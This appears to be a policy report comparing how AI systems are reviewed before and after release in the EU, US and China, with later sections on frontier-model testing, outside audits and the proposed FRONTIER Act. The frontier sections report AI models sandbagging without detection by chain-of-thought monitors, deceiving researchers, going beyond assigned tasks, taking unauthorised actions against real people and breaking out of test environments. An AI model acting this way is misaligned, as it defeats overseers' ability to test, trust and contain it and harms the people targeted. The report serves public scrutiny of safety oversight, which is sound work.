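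None of this applies yet, because the amendment delayed the start by 16 months for the eight listed areas and by a year for regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states being slow to set up the system for assessing products. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some countries had fallen behind in appointing the authorities that designate notified bodies.

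The shortages of standards and notified bodies make each other worse. If the standards still don't exist in December 2027, and the Commission hasn't issued specifications to replace them, every developer of high-risk biometric AI will need a notified body. Notified bodies that already assess regulated products have until January 28, 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act.

The exemption for systems already on the market also gives developers a good reason to launch early. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, it covers later copies of the same model, so a company needs to have lawfully sold only one unit before the deadline. In 2029, a private hospital could therefore buy hiring software that had never undergone even a self-assessment under the Act.

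### How the US clears AI medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required premarket review of many medical devices for decades, and it applies the same system to devices that use AI. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes three classes of device, from low to high risk. Most AI devices are in the moderate-risk class, and their makers usually seek clearance through a procedure called 510(k).

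Under 510(k), the maker must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market. The maker supplies the evidence, and the FDA decides whether it is good enough after comparing the two products' intended use, technology and performance in tests. For example, a program that flags possible strokes on brain scans can get clearance by performing about as well as an older program that does the same job.

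A new kind of low- or moderate-risk device has no older device to be compared with, so its maker can use a procedure called De Novo. Once FDA has classified the device, later makers can use 510(k) by comparing their own products with it. PolicyRisk's *FDA Eases Path for AI Radiology Tools* describes how this happened with software that takes measurements from medical images. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

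Few AI devices take the harder routes. Of the 1,430 on FDA's list at the end of 2025, 1,376 (96%) had been cleared through 510(k), according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Medical Device Authorization* (2026), a software vendor's count, found 1,614 devices on the list in September 2026, with 96% cleared through 510(k) and 40 authorized through De Novo.

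Comparison with an older device is quick to explain and fairly cheap to prove, but if the older program was mediocre, the new one may only need to be mediocre too. Small differences can also add up when each device becomes the comparison for the next. The FDA does examine whether a maker's studies suit the device's intended use, according to its *AI-Enabled Medical Device List*. But RAPS (2025), a society for regulatory professionals, reported that a study of 903 listed devices found gaps in the evidence behind them. RSNA, the radiologists' society, says that developers have trained most medical imaging models only on past records, and that relatively few trials follow new patients. A program that does well on old scans from one hospital can still do badly on new scans from another.

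In October 2025, a petition on behalf of the Australian company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt certain radiology software from review if its maker already had clearance for a similar product. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, the company argues that American patients are losing out because useful tools reach other countries sooner. RSNA objected that the exemption would also cover entirely new products built on untried designs.

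In April 2026, the FDA refused a request to exempt radiology AI devices from 510(k) review. It wrote that "Holding a 510(k) clearance may not reflect that a manufacturer is proficient", even in the processes used to develop the cleared device (quoted in Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*). It was also concerned about false results, uneven performance and the limits of monitoring devices after release, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. The refusal seems right on the evidence. Harrison.ai may well be correct that delay harms patients, but a company's success with one program is weak evidence that its next one works.

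### Approving changes before they happen

Premarket review is awkward for software, which developers keep changing. FDA normally requires a new submission for an important change to a device. Since 2022, US law has let makers avoid some of these submissions with a "predetermined change control plan", which FDA reviews along with the original device.

The plan has three parts, according to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The maker describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their likely effects. For example, a company that sells software for flagging possible lung tumours might plan to retrain it on images from a new brand of scanner, test it on 1,000 scans that weren't used to train it, and release the new version only if it misses no more tumours than the old one.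 If FDA accepts the plan and the new version passes, the company can release it without another submission. It would need a new submission to make the software detect broken ribs too, unless the plan already covered that change.

Similarly, the EU requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but exempts changes to a system that continues to learn if the developer set them out in its original assessment. China's looser standard requires developers to reassess the model themselves after important updates.

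Advance approval of changes works best when the maker can predict them and measure whether they succeeded. Generative AI makes both harder, because a chatbot can answer almost any question and may answer the same one differently each time. As of June 2026, FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device, according to the Congressional Research Service. In August, FDA (2026) asked in a discussion paper how it should assess these devices before release and monitor them afterwards. RAPS's *GenAI* reported that the agency received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice.

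In July, FDA (2026) named the first participant in TEMPO, a pilot programme for digital health devices. According to 康 (2026), a Taiwanese news report, the pilot allows some generative AI devices to reach patients before FDA has authorised them, so that the agency can learn from real use. FDA may learn things that laboratory tests could not show, but the first patients will be using devices that have not passed the usual review. By September, the pilot had admitted products from Cadence and Limbic.

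### How the three systems compare

| | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | Public generative AI services | High-risk AI | AI medical devices |
| Who tests | Developer | Developer, plus a notified body in some cases | Developer |
| Standard | 31 risks with numerical pass marks | The AI Act's requirements, such as risk management and human oversight | Usually, similarity to an older device |
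| Who can refuse before sale | Cyberspace authorities | Notified body, if one is required | FDA |
| In force | Yes | From December 2027 and August 2028 | Yes |

The clearest figures on delay are the EU's 12 and 16 months, caused by late preparation by governments and standards bodies rather than slow reviews. The Chinese and American systems are at least working at a steady pace. The FDA's list grew by about 184 devices in the first eight months of 2026, or 23 a month, almost the same as China's rate for new AI services. These rates don't measure how long each applicant waited or how many companies gave up before applying.

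The EU's law covers the widest range of uses but requires an outside assessment for few of them. China's filing requirement probably wouldn't apply to the hospital chain's hiring tool, because the public can't use it, and FDA wouldn't review the tool because it isn't a medical device. FDA's coverage also depends on what a developer claims. Software for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" is not a medical device if it is unrelated to disease. The maker of a chatbot for anxious people might therefore avoid review by promising better wellbeing instead of treatment, much as a New York employer can avoid a bias audit by giving its software's score less weight.

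After release, the EU's checks are the most thorough on paper, but only for systems certified by a notified body, which must carry out periodic audits and can test the system again. For a self-certified system, the developer follows its own monitoring plan, and the Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on what these plans should contain. Chinese developers must monitor their services continuously and employ enough staff to do so. In the US, makers must report adverse events, but a radiologist who overrules a bad AI reading may never realise there is anything to report. Congress has told FDA to say whether it needs new powers to monitor how AI devices perform once hospitals are using them.

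## How are the most capable AI models tested before release?

In the United States and Britain, a frontier AI developer can release a new model without government approval. The developer runs most of the safety tests itself and decides what to do about the results. Government institutes and outside evaluators can test the model before release only if the developer gives them access.

### What the testers do

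Most frontier developers use a two-stage process, according to the Frontier Model Forum, their industry group. The company's own staff first test whether the model has a dangerous capability, such as the ability to substantially help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. If the model crosses a threshold in the company's safety policy, they add safeguards, test them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers such as OpenAI also test whether the model deceives people or acts outside its instructions.

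To test whether a model could help someone build a weapon, experts identify the steps where most people would get stuck, and testers ask the model about those steps, for example about laboratory procedure. Letting someone try to build the weapon would be unsafe. The choice of questions matters because a model can know as much about pathogens as a microbiology student without being much use to someone trying to make a weapon.

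Cyber tests are more direct because testers can build a practice system and see whether the model breaks into it. In a common exercise called "capture the flag", the model must find a piece of text hidden in a deliberately insecure system. The Frontier Model Forum warns that such exercises may measure skill at puzzles rather than at real attacks.

A low score may mean that the model lacks the skill, or that the testers didn't find how to draw it out. OpenAI handled this uncertainty sensibly when it tested GPT-6 Astra. In early August 2026 it announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities. It then expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Less than four weeks later it released the model, after concluding that Astra met the "Critical"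 threshold in its safety policy. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

To test the safeguards, OpenAI's staff and outsiders tried to "jailbreak" Astra, or trick it into giving help it should refuse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also describes automated attacks and repeat tests of tricks that had worked on earlier models. Such tests can find weaknesses but can't prove that none remain. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%, and a popular model will face far more attempts than that, from attackers who learn from their failures.

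For the alignment tests, which cover deception and overstepping, OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Like the FDA's usual test for medical devices, this comparison measures a new product against an older one, so the lower rate may still be unacceptable.

OpenAI also found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its "chain of thought", the written reasoning that the company monitors for signs of trouble. When testers told Astra to underperform on a test, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI said these findings came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, but they still make the other test results a little harder to trust.

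The company then decides whether to release the model. Under these policies, reaching a threshold usually triggers more precautions rather than a ban. OpenAI planned to limit Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers at first, while making the rest of the model widely available.

An outside evaluator may re-run the company's tests, check whether the evidence supports its conclusions, or attack the model with different methods. The company chooses which evaluators to invite, when, and how much to show them. Re-running a test properly requires a nearly identical model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, which the Frontier Model Forum says is often difficult to arrange. Simply repeating a test can catch mistakes. OpenAI (2026) misconfigured its evaluation of Astra on HealthBench, a test of answers about health, and corrected the published scores on September 22,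 almost three weeks after the model's release.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model fell short on safety, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had shown what the company considered high levels of deception. It would also go beyond its assigned task without checking back for directions. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, cites reports that it tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers during internal testing.

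OpenAI gave up an imminent launch in a very competitive market because of its own test results, which is the best evidence that a voluntary review can stop a product. The loss was limited, since the company had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and could keep selling it. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026).

The decision is weaker evidence that OpenAI set the right standard, because OpenAI also chose the tests and judged the result. It also confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often developers shelve a model without announcing it, or release one that barely passed.

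### The US government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. The Trump administration renamed it and was expected to focus it on speeding up AI, but CAISI has continued to test models. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported. The agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after release. CAISI also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

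Government testing can continue after a product's release, even when the evaluators had early access. In 2025 CAISI used early access to ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user, to learn how the system worked. After the release, CAISI attacked the system and found new vulnerabilities, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025). The evaluators worked with OpenAI to fix security problems as they found them, which is faster than writing a report, but some users already had the product.

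On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that created a separate process for models with advanced hacking abilities. He had refused to sign an earlier version in May because he feared it would weaken America's lead over China, according to O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*. The process has four steps:

1. National security agencies build classified tests of cyber capability.
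2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model's results make it a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer releases the model, starting with "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

The developer can decline to take part. Even if it takes part and the results are alarming, the order gives the government no authority to block the launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

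The White House finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. The order makes the tests and the threshold secret, but not the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*). CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10 (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

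Most public knowledge of its contents comes from unnamed sources. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) reports that it covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national security risks, but that officials have not clearly defined either term. Officials from several agencies will carry out the review. During the 30 days, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, with detailed logs and limits on its employees' access.

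Officials reportedly want to test models that are as close to launch-ready as possible. The results will then apply to roughly the product people will use. But a company that has already set a launch date has less time to fix a serious problem and more reason to argue that the problem isn't serious.

The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nolan notes that this excludes the Chinese models that most worry US officials. A voluntary American scheme would probably not have covered Alibaba or DeepSeek anyway, but it could have covered open models from American companies. Testing before release is especially useful for open models because developers can't take them back once people have copied them.

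### Britain's tests go wrong

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute evaluated the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, giving them internet access and turning off important safeguards. According to Nolan, the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including creating false identities and sending deceptive emails. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions. The institute said the actions came from a few connected behaviours, not 19 separate incidents.

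Turning off safeguards is a reasonable way to learn what a model can do, since a determined attacker might get past them. But it makes the 19 actions poor evidence of how the finished products behave, and better evidence that the tests can be dangerous. The institute is now adding network controls and real-time monitoring.

Private testers have had similar trouble. In August, Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company's systems during a cyber test, after the outside firm Irregular misconfigured the test environment. Anthropic and OpenAI had already disclosed breaches of their own. Wider access for evaluators would therefore require strict security measures, which small research groups may struggle to afford.

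### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A review at release comes too late for some risks, because developers use their models internally first. An unreleased OpenAI model played a key role in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI has since introduced alignment tests that models such as Astra must pass before staff can use them.

METR, a US research group that evaluates AI, examined a different internal risk at Anthropic by trying to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Faster research could leave less time to test each model or to notice that the company's precautions no longer suit the model.

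A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave the team free use of its models for the work. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

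METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main estimate, based on an index that combines many benchmarks, was a ratio of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable methods gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. If it is right, then without AI Anthropic would have improved its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of about 1.9 times.

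Readers can't check much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. According to the report, Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered, and it published a table describing the omitted material.

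Anthropic's reason is plausible, since publishing methods for speeding up AI research could make the risk worse. It also suits the company, because the same information is commercially valuable. METR accepted that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

Anthropic also cancelled part of the review midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion about how the company divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe. METR was only partly independent by Bogen's test, because it controlled its conclusions but Anthropic could narrow the questions and withhold the evidence.

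METR did criticise Anthropic within those limits. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In a review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) accepted that the risk was very low but thought the report gave inadequate evidence for this. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one.

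On November 10, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company attributed this to its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not to what it had observed from current ones. The timing alone doesn't show whether METR's work influenced the decision.

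### The arguments over voluntary access

Outsiders can contribute at every step, but the company makes almost all the decisions:

| Step | Who does the work | Outsiders' time and access | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for biological, chemical and cyber misuse | Company staff, plus government institutes and outside evaluators by agreement | Up to 30 days for government review under the US framework | The company, except that the NSA director decides which models the US framework covers |
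| Tests of safeguards | Company staff and outside testers | As agreed with the company | The company |
| Tests for deception and overstepping | Company staff, sometimes with outside evaluators | As agreed with the company | The company |
| Release | The company | None required | The company |

Supporters of voluntary access can point to its speed. The White House completed its framework two months after the order, while the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI by more than a year. This comparison favors the White House because voluntary rules are easier to finish than compulsory ones. But developers move quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna in a single month, and a long compulsory review could finish after the company had replaced the model under review.

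Companies may also give more access to an evaluator they trust. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a one-month pilot in early 2026 in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The companies had no right to approve the final report. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start running without permission on a small scale, but could not make such an operation hard to shut down.

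METR gave up some freedom in exchange for this access. Any company could withdraw from the pilot silently before approving the use of its information. METR frankly acknowledges that it held back some unflattering claims that were neither firmly defensible nor especially relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, though customers and regulators would want them.

Government testers have access to classified knowledge that private evaluators usually lack. An official who knows how a weapons programme works can tell whether a model's answer would really help. Secret questions are also less likely to end up in a model's training data. China's standard, by contrast, lets developers write the questions for their own tests.

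The NSA director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside government is in a good position to catch errors, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The federation, a US policy group, proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments in secure facilities and that the government publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Both changes look practical, and neither would reveal the test questions.

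The secrecy also makes unequal treatment hard to detect. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told O'Brien that the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it is in conflict with, such as Anthropic, which was in a legal dispute with the administration over a Pentagon contract. Smaller developers worry that customers will prefer "government-approved" models from the few companies that helped shape the framework. Nobody has shown that officials have favoured any company, but an excluded company would find favouritism difficult to prove because the definitions and the list of partners are secret.

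The government's lack of power to block a release is harder to defend. It matters little when a developer is cautious, as OpenAI was in September, but a less cautious developer could decline the government's review, or accept it and ignore the results. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra in October, the June order would have given officials no way to stop it.

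## Who must hire an outside auditor for frontier AI?

Few frontier developers have a legal duty to hire an outside auditor. Among the main US state laws on frontier AI, only Illinois's requires an audit. An EU code commits its signatories to outside testing, and six American companies have promised audits that no law requires. A bill in Congress would require audits nationwide.

| Rule | Force | Role of outsiders |
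|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | None required, but the developer must disclose any role they had |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | No audit required |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding law, enacted in 2026 | Yearly audit |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary to sign, but a way to meet binding duties | Testing of new models, with exceptions |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Check on whether the company's controls work |
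| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Yearly audit, plus a licensed verifier for the largest developers |

### The state laws

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, called a frontier AI framework. The developer must explain how it uses outsiders to assess those risks. When it releases a new model, it must also disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act closely resembles California's law.

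Illinois requires developers to have an independent audit every year, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by Transparency Coalition, which advised on the bill's wording. *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, a commentary from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the required audit as the main difference between the Illinois law and the other two. The law also covers the auditor's access, record-keeping and the publication of results. Developers must publish a framework, which the auditor can check, and update it annually.

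California and Virginia have begun to regulate auditors before requiring anyone to hire one. California's AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and bars unregistered auditors from selling AI audits. The state's SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that would assess frontier developers. Virginia's HB 797 orders a study of how to license IVOs, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

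There is a good case for setting up a registry of auditors before requiring audits, though a registry alone doesn't give anyone a reason to order an audit. New York City required bias audits without approving or listing anyone to do them, and one auditor used scores from a random number generator.

### The EU's code for general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test for "systemic risks" and reduce them. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules. Developers can show compliance by following the *Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it must show compliance another way.

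Signatories must have qualified outsiders test a new model for each systemic risk, in addition to testing it themselves. They can skip the outside tests if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable, for example after leaving a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

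The exemption for developers that search for an outside auditor and can't find one is practical, because few people can test a frontier model for help with biological weapons. But the exemption gives developers little reason to make the work attractive to auditors. A company that offered a low fee and a tight schedule might get no suitable applicants, and could then release the model after only its own tests.

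After release, signatories must give some outside evaluators free access to their most capable models and must not retaliate against them for testing in good faith. That gives uninvited auditors some of the protection they otherwise lack.

The code requires evaluations rather than audits, so the outsiders don't have to check whether the company kept its own safety promises.

### The White House accord

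President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on September 29, 2026. Most of the companies sent their chief executives, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

The accord is two pages long. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the text, under which each company should:

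1. run "robust internal controls" that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep the models from hacking into systems in unintended ways;
2. empower an internal team to make sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems;
3. "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended"; and
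4. have an independent committee of its board oversee all this and receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

The words about hacking followed a series of embarrassing disclosures. Mascellino notes that Anthropic alone had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission.

The accord gave no dates, so the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some in December. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors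 have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor for a three-year audit.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The accord doesn't define "independent", and none of its four commitments requires a company to publish the auditor's findings. Outsiders may therefore learn little more than whether each company hired an auditor.

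Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is a little harsh, since a company policing itself would not normally invite an outsider to report to its board. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters the accord was "a start", and according to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

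### Following a plan and having a good one

Under the accord, the auditor checks whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. This is a compliance audit, which establishes whether the company followed its own plan. Judging whether the plan is safe enough requires an adequacy review.

Suppose a company plans to ask each new model 200 questions about making biological weapons and to add safeguards if the model answers more than 60% correctly. A compliance auditor would check that staff asked the questions, marked the answers honestly and added safeguards when required. Someone reviewing the plan's adequacy would ask whether the questions cover the steps where real attackers get stuck, why the limit is 60% and not 30%, and whether the safeguards would stop a determined person. If a model scored 59%, the company would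 pass its compliance audit without adding safeguards, even if the model were dangerous.

Compliance audits also give companies a reason to promise less, since each strict and precise commitment adds a way to fail. A company that promises only to "consider appropriate measures" can hardly fail. Publishing the plans helps somewhat, because critics can point out the vague ones.

Still, a compliance audit can catch companies that neglect their own precautions, as some do at times. According to New York Times reporting cited by Duball, OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before one of the company's models attacked Hugging Face. Executives had called for faster testing, which went ahead without appropriate security checks. An auditor who interviewed those staff and reported to the board might have made the warning harder to ignore.

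Adequacy matters more for safety than compliance, but it is much harder to judge. A compliance auditor can compare records with a document, while adequacy often has no agreed standard. The Center for Democracy & Technology finds little agreement even on which risks are most important or how they might arise. Auditors can still judge adequacy to some extent, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report.

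### The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require both kinds of review. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9925, and the office of Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has published a summary. Duball reports that Trump continues to oppose federal legislation on AI safety.

The bill covers developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The duty to hire outsiders depends on the developer's size over the previous 36 months, counting its affiliates:

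| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Over $50 million | Over $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Compliance audit | Yearly | Yearly |
| Adequacy review by a licensed IVO | No | Ongoing, with a report at least every six months |

A developer falls into either tier only if it exceeds both the revenue and the spending limits. A company that raised $15 billion from investors, spent all of it on training and earned $40 million in three years would need no outside review, however capable its model. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the limits on computing power, revenue and spending but could not lower them. This restriction is odd because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability.

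Developers in both tiers would have to publish a frontier AI framework and hire an outside auditor each year to check that they had followed it. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company could not pass its audit by committing to very little. The auditor would have to show competence, including experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other. The developer could pay the auditor, but the fee could not depend on the result.

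The auditor would get timely access to the staff, systems and unredacted records reasonably necessary for the work, but the developer could require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These limits would protect trade secrets but make it hard for anyone to check the auditor's work later.

The auditor would report whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its framework, explain any important departures and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. A violation could cost up to $1 million a day, about ten minutes of revenue for a company earning $50 billion a year.

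### What a licensed verifier would do

Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. The Under Secretary would license IVOs, and their reviews would cover both the models a company releases and those it uses only internally.

The bill's standard for adequacy requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its "catastrophic risk", given the likelihood and size of each. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, committing an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The definition excludes discrimination and addiction, however many people they affect.

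Weighing a model's benefits against the risk of catastrophe may be close to impossible in practice. Suppose a model would save 50 lives by speeding up medical research but has a one in 10,000 chance of causing an incident that kills 100,000 people. Expected deaths are ten, so the model passes. If the chance is one in 1,000, expected deaths are 100 and the model fails. Nobody can reliably estimate such a chance to within a factor of ten, and much of the evidence about benefits would come from the company that wants to sell the model.

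The verifier might therefore resort to checking procedures, as auditors of online platforms did when the Digital Services Act required them to judge whether safeguards were "effective". The bill gives the Under Secretary some ways to prevent this. Each applicant for a licence must submit a plan describing its tests and measurements, and the Under Secretary can grant the licence only after finding every part of the plan adequate. All assessments would also have to meet minimum requirements. But verifiers could still use quite different methods, and a developer could choose the verifier whose methods suited it best.

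The regular cycle would work like this:

1. The IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO what it has done or will do about any recommendations.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a response that includes this opinion, and publishes a redacted version of the report.

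Sending the report to both at once improves on most existing audits because the developer can't delay bad news or negotiate the wording of a finished report. If new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have seven days to report it. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a serious incident.

The bill does not directly require developers to follow the recommendations, but the Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action is compulsory. The bill also does not require the IVO to approve a model before release. A developer could launch a model the day after one report and wait up to six months for the next, although an IVO that was monitoring the company properly should already know about the model.

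The duty to hire an IVO would begin no earlier than a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one able to take on a client, and it would never begin if nobody qualified for a licence.

### How a verifier could lose its licence

The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence if the IVO:

- submitted a materially misleading or inaccurate plan;
- departed from its plan in a way that seriously impaired its work;
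- lost its independence from the AI industry;
- relied on methods that new technology had made obsolete;
- failed to meet its other duties under the bill; or
- verified models that turned out not to be safe enough.

An IVO would have a defence to the last of these if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives the IVO a strong reason to put its doubts in writing, which should make it less willing to pass a doubtful model to keep a client happy. The defence might also lead IVOs to write reports with so many warnings that the important ones are hard to find.

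Supporters of private verifiers often compare them to financial auditors. The Transparency Coalition argues that accounting firms stake their reputations on each audit they sign, and that a single fraud can destroy a firm, as happened to Arthur Andersen after it approved Enron's accounts. The comparison only partly supports their case, because the risk to its reputation did not stop Andersen from approving those accounts.

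The bill would also make a licensed IVO immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless the IVO's "willful misconduct" caused death or serious injury. An IVO that had followed the rules could not be guilty of such misconduct. Without some protection, firms would probably refuse the work, since one incident could bankrupt them. But with this much protection, the main penalty for a careless IVO would be losing its licence.

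Other critics doubt that audits are enough. Duball reports that Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that reducing the harm from AI requires "robust legal liability, regulation" and an end to the race between developers. The FRONTIER Act's immunity would not cover developers, so people could still sue them under ordinary law.

OpenAI and the other five signatories to the White House accord have accepted outside auditors, but so far no one can enforce the agreement. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord, though her firm sells the accredited assessments that a stricter rule would require.

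### Power to stop a model

If an IVO found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use with or without a referral.

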